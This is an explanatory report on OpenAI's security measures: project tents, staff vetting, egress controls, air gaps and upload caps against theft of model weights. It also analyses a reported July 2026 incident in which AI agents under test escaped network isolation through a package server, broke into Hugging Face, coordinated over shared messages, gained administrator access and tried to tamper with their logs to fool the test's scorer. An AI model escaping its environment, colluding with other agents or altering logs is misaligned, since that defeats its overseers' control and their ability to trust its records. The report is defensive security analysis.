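OpenAI restricts some projects to selected staff, a practice it calls information tenting. The best-documented tent covered the reasoning model o1, which was codenamed Q* and later Strawberry.

An employee joins a tent when OpenAI "reads in" that person, a phrase government agencies use for giving someone access to a secret programme. City AM reports that the system separates even senior staff, so seniority alone is not enough for admission. OpenAI has not published its criteria for admission or said who applied them to Strawberry.

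In shared office spaces, members could discuss Strawberry only with other members. If a colleague from another project sat down at their lunch table, they had to change the subject or move.

The tents separated code and data as well as conversations, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI confirmed part of this in 2026, telling Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, as NDTV reported. Most of its other code was in a monorepo, a single shared store where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. A tent therefore protects only code that has been moved out of the monorepo.

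OpenAI also restricted access to some internal messages. An engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 recalls in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company ran almost entirely on Slack and had "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions". If project members kept their discussions in restricted workspaces, an intruder like the one in 2023 would find less in the company-wide channels.

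The Strawberry tent existed at least six months before R1. In July 2024 a source told Reuters that the project's workings were "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI" (*Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, 2024).

The same article shows how much information can leak from a project tent. Its reporters had seen an internal document in May describing OpenAI's plan for Strawberry models to search the internet on their own and carry out "deep research". Two people had watched demonstrations that OpenAI employees told them were of Q*. The company was also hinting to developers and other outsiders that much better reasoning was coming.

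The document described what Strawberry was for but not how it worked. One source described the method in general terms, comparing it to a 2022 Stanford technique in which a model improves by generating its own training data. A competitor would have learned from the article which line of research OpenAI considered promising, but would still have had to work out the details. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the project's purpose for long, since it intended to sell the result.

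### How much one account reveals

Imagine a company with 200 staff and five secret projects. Without tents, anyone who takes over an employee's account can read about all five. Now suppose the company introduces tents. It assigns 165 people to one project each and 30 people to two, and admits its five leaders to everything. The average account then opens

$$\frac{165 \times 1 + 30 \times 2 + 5 \times 5}{200} = 1.25 \text{ projects.}$$

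If the company spreads people evenly, each project has 50 members. If each account independently has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the *n* accounts that can open a particular project is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| | Without tents | With tents |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that an average account opens | 5 | 1.25 |
| Accounts that open a particular project | 200 | 50 |
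| Yearly chance that a thief reaches that project | 87% | 39% |
| Projects that a leader's account opens | 5 | 5 |

Tents reduce the average loss from one stolen account by three-quarters, but they reduce the yearly chance of losing a particular project by only a little over half. The chance that a thief gets into at least one account stays at 87 per cent, because the company still has 200 accounts. A thief who can choose will target one of the five leaders, whose accounts reveal as much as before. The company could reduce that danger by leaving its leaders out of tents they do not need.

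Tents also prevent some useful conversations. The same company's 200 employees form 19,900 possible pairs, and without tents any two of them can discuss any project. With tents, only about 5,900 pairs share a project. Most of the other 14,000 pairs would never have had a useful conversation about their work, but the company cannot know in advance which pairs would have.

### "Everything or nothing"

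One of the Financial Times' sources said of the early tents that "you either had everything or nothing". An engineer trying to make a reasoning model run faster, for example, would need to know how long its answers are and how much memory it uses, but not how her colleagues trained it. Under an all-or-nothing rule, they would have to either show her the training method or do without her help.

OpenAI later loosened the rule. The same source said more people were "being read in on the things they need to be", without gaining access to the rest. The engineer could then get her figures and nothing else, which would be better for her work and the company's security. But someone has to divide the project's documents into parts, decide who needs which, and revisit those decisions as the work changes.

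The coverage of the article describes slower work and frustrated teams but doesn't measure the delay. *Reflections on OpenAI* gives a better idea of what the company stood to lose. It describes a place where researchers followed their own ideas and people moved quickly between teams. When the group building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needed help to meet its launch date, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined it the next day. The group built the whole product in seven weeks. A strict tent would have slowed such a transfer, because the engineers would have needed admission to the project before anyone could tell them what the work was.

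Tents can also lead people to duplicate work, since they cannot see what other teams have done. The author saw three or four early versions of Codex and about half a dozen pieces of software for the same routine jobs. He attributes this to a habit of starting projects without asking permission, so OpenAI would have had some duplication even without tents, but tents would make it harder to find.

He also says that the best research managers are rare, and that they are valuable because they combine many separate efforts into one large training run. These managers have to belong to several tents, so a spy would learn the most from them, but restricting their access would also hurt OpenAI the most.

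### What a fingerprint adds to a badge

An ordinary door badge works for anyone holding it, including someone who has borrowed or found it. A fingerprint scanner checks the person instead. When an employee registers, the system stores a numerical description of their fingerprint. At the door, it scans the finger again and opens the lock if the new description is similar enough to the stored one. The company has to choose how close the match must be. A lenient setting may admit the wrong person, while a strict one will sometimes keep out an employee with a cut or wet finger.

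McKay reports that OpenAI requires fingerprint scans only for certain areas of its offices. The scans can limit a room to a tent's members, who can then talk freely and leave diagrams on a whiteboard. They also produce a more reliable record of who came in, which helps investigators if something goes missing.

An employee can still let a stranger past a fingerprint lock by holding the door open. The lock also does nothing to stop a remote hacker or an authorised researcher who photographs a whiteboard. If someone steals the stored fingerprint data, the company cannot replace its employees' fingerprints as it could their badges.

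The only public evidence for the scanners comes from the Financial Times' sources. The evidence for the tents is stronger, because Reuters had described the secrecy around Strawberry a year earlier and OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it was dividing up internal information.

### What vetting can find

By June 2024, again before R1, OpenAI, Google and other firms were screening employees and job candidates more strictly, according to a Financial Times report that month cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The companies feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to get at their secrets.

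OpenAI has not described its background checks in detail. In one job advertisement, it warns applicants that a criminal record could lead it to withdraw a conditional offer, because the work involves confidential information and secure systems. Background checks can also reveal an invented degree, a false identity or an undeclared job with a competitor. They are much less useful against a candidate whom an intelligence service has chosen for a spotless record, or an honest employee who gets into debt three years after being hired.

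Spies are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. *Reflections on OpenAI* puts the company's staff at over 3,000 in mid-2025. Suppose three of 3,000 employees are spies, and a screening programme catches half of all spies but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag an average of 1.5 spies and about 60 innocent people. Only about one in 40 people flagged would be a spy, so the company could not treat a flag as proof.

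Investigators may be tempted to narrow such a list by nationality. City AM links the tighter security to worries about xenophobia in the industry, where many engineers are of Asian descent. The Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks added to the pressure in April 2026, when they sent identical letters to OpenAI and eight other companies, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of those had direct or indirect privileged access to model weights.

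The senators also asked how the companies vetted people in privileged roles, how they detected insider threats and whether they kept monitoring such staff after hiring them. These questions are better than asking for a count of Chinese nationals, because they apply to every employee who could do serious damage. Such a count would not have included the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding a recorder.

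### Layoffs in the insider-risk team

An insider-risk team monitors employees after their background checks, looking for warning signs such as a researcher resigning and then downloading thousands of files from a project he never worked on. By May 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an investigator to analyse "anomalous activities", and presented the job as part of its commitment to the White House.

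In June 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times article, OpenAI laid off some members of this team, as The Information reported (recounted in Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). OpenAI confirmed the layoffs and said it had to adapt the team to a wider range of threats as the company grew.

Oddly, OpenAI cut the team that watches for dishonest insiders while telling staff they had to work in tents because of the risk of espionage. It may have wanted different skills. In an undated advertisement, OpenAI seeks an engineer to write rules for detecting "access abuse and intellectual property theft" and to automate investigations. Software can check far more activity than a few investigators can, but a person still has to find out why someone downloaded a file. In another advertisement, OpenAI seeks an investigator to look for leaks from secure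 manufacturing and "stealth" programmes. The advertisements show that the company still wanted to catch dishonest insiders, but not whether the team became stronger or weaker after the layoffs.

OpenAI was still investigating its staff in September 2026. That month its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about the internal designs of its models. Some of them had sent him disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

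OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, who denied leaking anything to reporters. Korbak defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice. Such messages protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone, but they also delete the record that might have settled this dispute.

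Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, but still had it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If she is right, the company enforced secrecy strictly but neglected the principle of least privilege, under which it should have removed her access as soon as she no longer needed it.

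The dismissals also suggest that secrecy makes outside safety review harder, as well as slowing product development. The three researchers worried about new model designs that might hide more of a model's reasoning from the people supervising it. An outside expert cannot judge that danger well without knowing something about the design, which is among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI said it already worked with outside safety organisations and had let researchers from two of them, METR and Redwood Research, assess its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

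### The weights OpenAI gave away

On 5 August 2025, four weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models for anyone to download. It had not done this with a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman called the new model "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025).

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and runs on a single GPU. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a consumer laptop, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025). OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies modify them and sell products based on them, and it cannot take the files back.

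Releasing the weights was consistent with the restrictions on staff. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model came close to matching o4-mini on some tests, and customers could already pay to use o4-mini. A competitor who downloaded gpt-oss got a capable model but not OpenAI's best one. OpenAI said it had trained the models with techniques informed by o3 and its other advanced systems. Publishing the weights let others use the results of those techniques without revealing the full training method.

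The release did reveal some things that OpenAI keeps secret in its other models. The company had to disclose the two models' architecture to make them usable. The models also show their full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning from customers, but a Chinese company could run gpt-oss on its own computers and collect as much reasoning as it liked without opening false accounts.

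## Offline systems and outbound connections blocked by default

According to sources cited by the Financial Times in July 2025, OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Both measures restrict what a machine can send out, so they make it harder to steal data even after an intruder has got in.

### From refusal to approval

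An ordinary office network restricts incoming connections much more than outgoing ones. Its firewall, the device or program that controls which traffic can pass, blocks most connections started from outside but lets an employee's laptop open almost any website. It may block a list of known malicious sites, but a thief inside the network can still send files to any server not on the list, including one he set up that morning.

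A company with deny-by-default egress instead uses a firewall to block all traffic leaving its network (egress), except connections to approved destinations on its allowlist. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the version of this rule in NIST's catalogue of security controls, "deny all, permit by exception," which applies to traffic in both directions.

A researcher at such a company might start a training program that needs a software package from a public website. When her machine tries to connect to the site, the firewall finds no match on the allowlist and drops the request, and her program eventually reports an error. The firewall also records the attempt. The security team can use these records to find intruders, because a machine that keeps trying to reach an unfamiliar server may be running software an intruder installed.

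The researcher asks for an exception. Under NIST's rules, which Open Security Architecture reprints, the company has to record why the work needs each exception and for how long. It also has to review its exceptions regularly and remove any it no longer needs. The security team might let only her project's machines connect, only to that website, for six weeks. An engineer adds the rule to the firewall with a note explaining it. The researcher runs the program again, and it gets the package.

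The protection depends on how narrow the exceptions are. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.6*, guidance on the equivalent rule for American defence contractors, gives the example of an administrator who decides that a new system only needs to send out web traffic. He tests the system, documents the rule and reviews it regularly. But if he does not also restrict the destinations, a thief can upload files to almost any website.

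OpenAI was blocking outbound connections by default well before the Financial Times article. In June 2024 it described such a policy for its research computers. *Security Measures*, an OpenAI document for customers, describes firewalls that block all traffic except a pre-established set in the company's cloud infrastructure. The 2025 change therefore probably tightened an existing rule or extended it to other internal systems.

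### Machines with no connection at all

An offline, or air-gapped, machine has no path to outside networks, so it needs no allowlist. To get a file off it, someone has to copy the file to a disk and carry it out of the building. A mistake in a firewall's settings can open a blocked network to the internet, but it can't connect a machine that has no network cable or wireless card.

Security specialists sometimes use "air gap" loosely. TechTarget's *Air gapping* distinguishes total physical separation from isolated systems that may share a rack with connected ones, and from "logical" air gaps, which rely on software. Even the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is meant to stop the most capable states, describes an air-gapped network that has no link to the internet but can connect offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted connections.

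Press reports differ on whether OpenAI's offline systems and its deny-by-default policy are separate measures. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025) lists them separately. The Decoder combines them, describing internal systems that stay offline unless they are explicitly approved for internet access. A system that can go online with approval is on a deny-by-default network and is not strictly air-gapped. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI air-gapped "portions" of its infrastructure. None of the three specifies which systems each measure covers.

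OpenAI cannot keep everything offline because, as it acknowledged in its May 2024 proposals, customers and researchers need online access to running models. It could more easily isolate stored copies of unreleased models, or design documents that only a few people use. It is not publicly known whether it has done so.

The evidence for restrictions on outbound connections is better. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety document published nine days after the Financial Times article, lists "egress controls" among the protections for model weights. In its later governance framework, OpenAI said it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) "with restricted egress by default". Neither description mentions computers that are completely offline.

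A true air gap for its best models would require a company to change how it works. Under the draft standard, programs that use the weights directly would run in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Staff would move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks. Relying on disks could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange results during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, by disk.

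An air-gapped network would also need new training data from outside, and an attacker could plant material in it to corrupt a model. Under the draft, new data would wait in a separate area until software and people had checked it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

### How long a model takes to leave

A company that keeps its machines connected can still limit how much data they send. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

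$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{terabytes}$$

A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so the whole model can leave in

$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{1.25\ \text{GB/s}} = 1{,}600\ \text{seconds} \approx 27\ \text{minutes.}$$

If the company lets only 1 gigabyte leave per day, the same theft takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would probably be worthless to a competitor, and the company would have had years to notice.

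A 50-kilobyte design note holds about 8,000 words of plain text, and the thief could send 20,000 such notes a day without exceeding the cap.

The 2,000-day figure applies if the thief takes the weights without compressing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that the thief could compress them to about one bit per parameter, which would shrink the hypothetical model to 125 gigabytes. According to the study, this work assumes that the thief can retrain the model afterwards, which would help repair the damage from such severe compression.

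| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 2,000 days |
| Weights at one bit per parameter | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 125 days |
| Design note | 50 KB | Less than a thousandth of a second | At once |

Four months is still a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, but a company that relied on the first figure would have overestimated how long a theft would take by a factor of sixteen. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between a company's internal systems, which would make it harder for a thief to collect the weights on a less protected machine before sending them out.

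An allowlist controls where data can go, but limiting how much can go there requires a separate cap. The press reports about OpenAI mention only the allowlist. OpenAI's governance framework limits how fast authorised staff can access unreleased models' parameters through approved interfaces. That would slow down an employee who tried to copy the parameters through one of those interfaces, but it doesn't cap the total data leaving the data centre.

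In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a measure closer to the one in the example. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary" controls on the rate at which data leaves the systems holding Anthropic's model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken through many of its other defences would still struggle to take a model before someone noticed. To limit the flow, the company first had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it says has also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

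### The difficulty of capping a popular product

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits for AI companies in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He considered the worst case, where an attacker completely controls the servers that answer customers. A limit is useful because it does not depend on recognising the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

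A cap on outbound data has to leave room for answers to customers. One gigabyte a day might be enough for a research cluster that sends out little besides results, but it would shut down ChatGPT. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 essay, estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are also about 1 terabyte. A cap just high enough for that text would therefore let a thief copy the weights out in about a day.

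These figures are rough, because the essay extrapolates from the traffic of OpenRouter, a much smaller service that gives customers access to many companies' models. One reader put both numbers at between 1 and 10 terabytes for each data centre, and the essay's author largely agreed. Within those ranges, the theft would take between a couple of hours and ten days.

Another reader pointed out that a thief who used the entire allowance would leave no room for the answers, and that OpenAI would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. The thief would therefore have to use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods, or accept that staff would start investigating long before the theft was complete.

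The company can gain more time by compressing its answers. It puts identical copies of a small language model inside and outside the data centre. Both copies make the same predictions for each token of an answer, so the inside copy needs to send only enough information to identify the token that the large model chose, which is very little when the token is predictable. On real conversations with chatbots, this reduced the text to about 18 per cent of its original size, or 9 per cent with small models adapted to particular subjects. The company could then lower its cap in proportion, and the one-day theft would take about five days, or about ten with the adapted models.

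A more extreme method sends only ten bits out of the data centre for each answer. A weak model outside drafts the answer, a strong model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, and the weak model then revises it. If this worked every time, the theft would take about 250 days. In tests, however, it corrected only 23 to 72 per cent of the weak model's wrong answers on easier sets of problems and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, so OpenAI could hardly sell it as a product.

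A thief can also hide stolen data inside answers that look normal, for example by choosing between "big" and "large" to represent a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to detect this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a separate server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have written that answer.

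The two results do not always match, because small rounding differences between machines can change a token when two choices are almost tied. A thief can hide some information in those near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on freely available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for stolen data. They calculate that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. The result is promising, but the company would need extra computers to check the answers, and its models would be much larger than those tested.

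### Why researchers need exceptions

Research computers need some outside connections to be useful. Researchers build their programs from software packages that other people maintain, and these packages need updates, often to fix security flaws. Researchers also use cloud services to store data and manage experiments, and they download new datasets. Their needs change between experiments, so the security team has to keep updating the allowlist.

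OpenAI keeps its allowlist short by using private connections to cloud services where it can. It may have to add an outside destination to the list for other needs.

Each approved connection is a possible way to take data out. A basic firewall checks which site a machine is connecting to, but not whose account it is using there. If the allowlist includes a public code-sharing site so that researchers can download packages, a dishonest researcher can also upload the company's code to his personal account. The company can allow only downloads, but a download request also carries some text, such as the file name, and a thief can put stolen information there. This method would be very slow for stealing 2 terabytes of weights, but it would work well for a design note.

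An exception can be abused even if the person who requested it is honest. OpenAI offers a similar control to customers of Codex, its coding agent, which has no internet access unless the customer turns it on. The customer can then limit access to an allowlist of sites. Simon Willison, a software developer, highlights an example from OpenAI's warnings in which a bug report asks the agent to run a command, supposedly to reproduce the fault. The command sends the customer's latest code change to an outside website. The allowlist prevents this only if the customer has not approved that site.

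A company can remove many exceptions to its block on outbound connections by keeping its own copy of public software on an internal server. Research machines get their packages from that server and never contact the public sites. But the server connects to both the research network and the internet, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to move between them. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems after its network isolation failed in July 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

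Old exceptions are also a danger. If a researcher forgets to remove access to a website after an experiment, an intruder could find a year later that her machine can still reach it. Expiry dates solve this, but they interrupt some experiments that run longer than planned. OpenAI has not published the length of its allowlist or how often it reviews the entries, so outsiders cannot tell how tightly it restricts outbound connections.

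### The 2025 measures against five threats

The table compares the measures reported in July 2025 with five ways of losing secrets. The entries are judgements based on how each measure works, because OpenAI has not published tests of the measures.

| Measure | Remote intruder | Spy on staff | Departing employee | Leak to the press | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project tents | Limit what one stolen account reveals | Limit him to his own projects | Leave him with less to remember | Reduce the number of people who know | No effect |
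| Closer vetting | No effect | May catch him before he starts | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Fingerprint locks | No effect | Keep him out of other teams' rooms | Keep him out after he leaves | Little effect | No effect |
| Offline computers | Very hard to reach from outside | Force him to carry material out | Prevent uploads, but not remembering | Little effect | No effect |
| Blocked outgoing connections | Make it harder to send files out | Make uploads harder | Make uploads harder before he leaves | Little effect | No effect |

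The two network measures are most useful against a remote intruder who wants model weights. They would probably have done little against the 2023 intruder, who read staff messages on Slack. Another company runs Slack over the internet, and employees need access to it. A thief who signs in with a stolen account can read employees' messages from his own computer, without sending anything through OpenAI's firewall.

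These controls are also weak against leaks to reporters. A journalist may need only one sentence about a secret project, and an employee can pass that on by phone from home. Tents help more because they reduce the number of employees who know about the project. For the same reason, they are the best of the five measures against a departing researcher, although the researcher still leaves with whatever they learned in their own tent.

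None of these measures stops someone from copying a model by distillation, because that requires only the answers the public product gives its users. The firewall has to let those answers out for the product to work.

A cap on outgoing data would not help either. In the hypothetical campaign against o1 described earlier, the copier would collect 800 million tokens of visible text. At two bytes per token, that is 1.6 gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of the text that OpenAI's models are estimated to write in a day. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would make stealing the full weights take more than five years, but the copier could still collect all of those answers in less than two days.

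Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets that a company must protect, because a rival can train on them. Their secure network, which has no systems that the public can reach, is meant mainly for a company whose best models are worth more to it for doing research than as products. OpenAI could protect an internal research model this way, but it could not sell that model's answers to the public from the same network.

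## The July 2026 failure of network isolation and the new controls

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment with no direct internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not looking for OpenAI's secrets. But a route that lets an agent reach the internet also lets data out. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI disclosed that a secret key from one of its own servers had ended up on an outside site.

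### An approved connection that led outside

The test machines were cut off from the internet but needed software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. That server had its own internet access, which package servers of this kind need.

On 9 July, OpenAI's block on outgoing connections worked as designed and stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which had flaws that JFrog did not yet know about. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". That was fair for direct connections, but the isolation depended on one complicated product having no serious flaws.

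OpenAI had also given many separate tests the same login for the server, which fit poorly with the principle of least privilege. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the server to leave each other messages, so a weakness one agent found became available to the rest. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

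On 19 July, agents also used a publicly known flaw in Linux, the operating system on the machine running their test environment, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI said the July events did not affect customer data.

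### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message system and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
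| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its role publicly |
| 26 August | | Published its technical report |

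On 27 June the responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test. That may have reassured them, since a model taking such a test is supposed to behave like a hacker. OpenAI has not explained the decision. Monitoring is little help if staff treat an alert as a normal part of the experiment, so the company needed a clear rule about which behaviour was unacceptable even in a hacking test.

OpenAI responded more forcefully on 5 July, but its changes were still too narrow. It removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weakness it had found and reported it to JFrog. But it still let untrusted agents contact a server with internet access, which was what had made the weakness dangerous. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

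When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not recognise it as the work of its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the delay "a total lack of oversight".

OpenAI later confirmed part of that criticism. It used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this software was not running on the tests in question. The company calculated that its improved system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after learning exactly what the agents had done, and a different kind of escape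 might be harder to recognise.

### What the new controls add to a block on outgoing connections

In July the agents got out through a connection that OpenAI's deny-by-default rule allowed. The company's August report therefore describes controls on what can happen through approved connections and on who can change them. Some of these controls were in place, and OpenAI was still introducing others.

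OpenAI is cutting outbound access to a small set of approved destinations and looking for indirect routes to the internet. For example, a test machine may be allowed to contact a package server that is allowed to contact a public website. A firewall that checks each connection separately will permit both, even though together they give the test machine a way out. OpenAI now has to consider whole routes, including those through cloud services and private network links. It had used private links to reduce its exposure to the internet, but they can also connect a sealed environment to a less protected one. The company removed Artifactory entirely from the affected research environment.

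OpenAI now bars high-risk or untrusted work from any direct or indirect internet access and enforces the ban with technical controls. Such work can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only if it needs them. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case. The stricter limits on high-risk work protect against an approver who underestimates a risky experiment, but they also rule out some useful experiments, such as testing how well an agent finds today's news.

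Firewall rules are computer settings, so an intruder with enough access can change them. This was a practical risk in July, when agents gained enough control of OpenAI's cloud systems to create new internet-facing entry points. OpenAI now enforces its limits at separate gateways and firewalls, and is adding controls to stop a research program or a compromised service from changing them.

OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run inside a sandboxed virtual machine. Separate network restrictions apply to the sandbox and to the wider group of machines, so an agent that breaks out of the sandbox should still be unable to reach the internet.

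The value of the extra layer depends on how independent it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer has a usable gap on one day in 100. If the gaps occur independently, both layers will be open on the same day about

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of the time, or once in 27 years. If both layers trust the same faulty server, they will fail together on one day in 100, or three or four times a year. Even separate layers may share a mistake if the same engineers designed them or tested them in the same way. Agents that search constantly for gaps also make it less likely that a brief failure will pass unnoticed.

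OpenAI is adding layered detection to the connections it still allows, with systems that look for signs of intrusion, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. An alarm for unusual volume is weaker than a fixed cap on outgoing data, because somebody has to respond to it, but it interferes less with legitimate work. The company is also placing tripwires in its systems. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate program would use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

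These systems need reliable records. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had tried hard to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that scored the test. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors used. A company has to keep such records out of the agent's reach, or a successful intruder may be able to erase the evidence.

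OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody found enough reason to stop it. The system now contacts staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and they must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also tightened access to model weights, which makes it harder for an intruder to get the model at all. It moved the saved versions of the research model that had driven the incident into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was also strengthening the protection and encryption of weights for its more capable models. These measures would also help against a human spy, since they leave fewer places from which to take a copy.

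These controls are hard to maintain because engineers constantly change the research systems. Two harmless-looking changes by different teams can together open a route to the internet. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for such routes. This makes sense because agents have found routes that people had missed, although the testing models may overlook some of the same things as the people who set their tasks.

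### Paused training and a delayed model

OpenAI said on 21 July that it was accepting slower research in return for stricter controls. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the incident and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

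OpenAI had to examine each kind of research separately before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which limited its delay. The company said the process had caused great cost and delay, but did not say how much money or research time it had lost.

OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being watched. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* called this "a substantial compute tax". This overhead is far higher than Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential computing, but that technology would not have stopped agents that OpenAI itself was running.

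The incident was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It slowed Astra's development, delayed its release, and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the delay would probably have happened even if the July tests had gone smoothly.

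By 1 September OpenAI was explaining how it would limit access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and government agencies from using the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into real systems during hacking tests. SecurityWeek linked these incidents to testing by the security firm Irregular. The reports make it less likely that OpenAI was simply careless, but they do not excuse the decision to continue after the June alert.

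### What the August report left out

Outsiders had been asking for a full account since July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. OpenAI partly met the demand for information with a 37-page report, in which it gave a detailed timeline and acknowledged embarrassing failures, including the decision not to stop the test in June.

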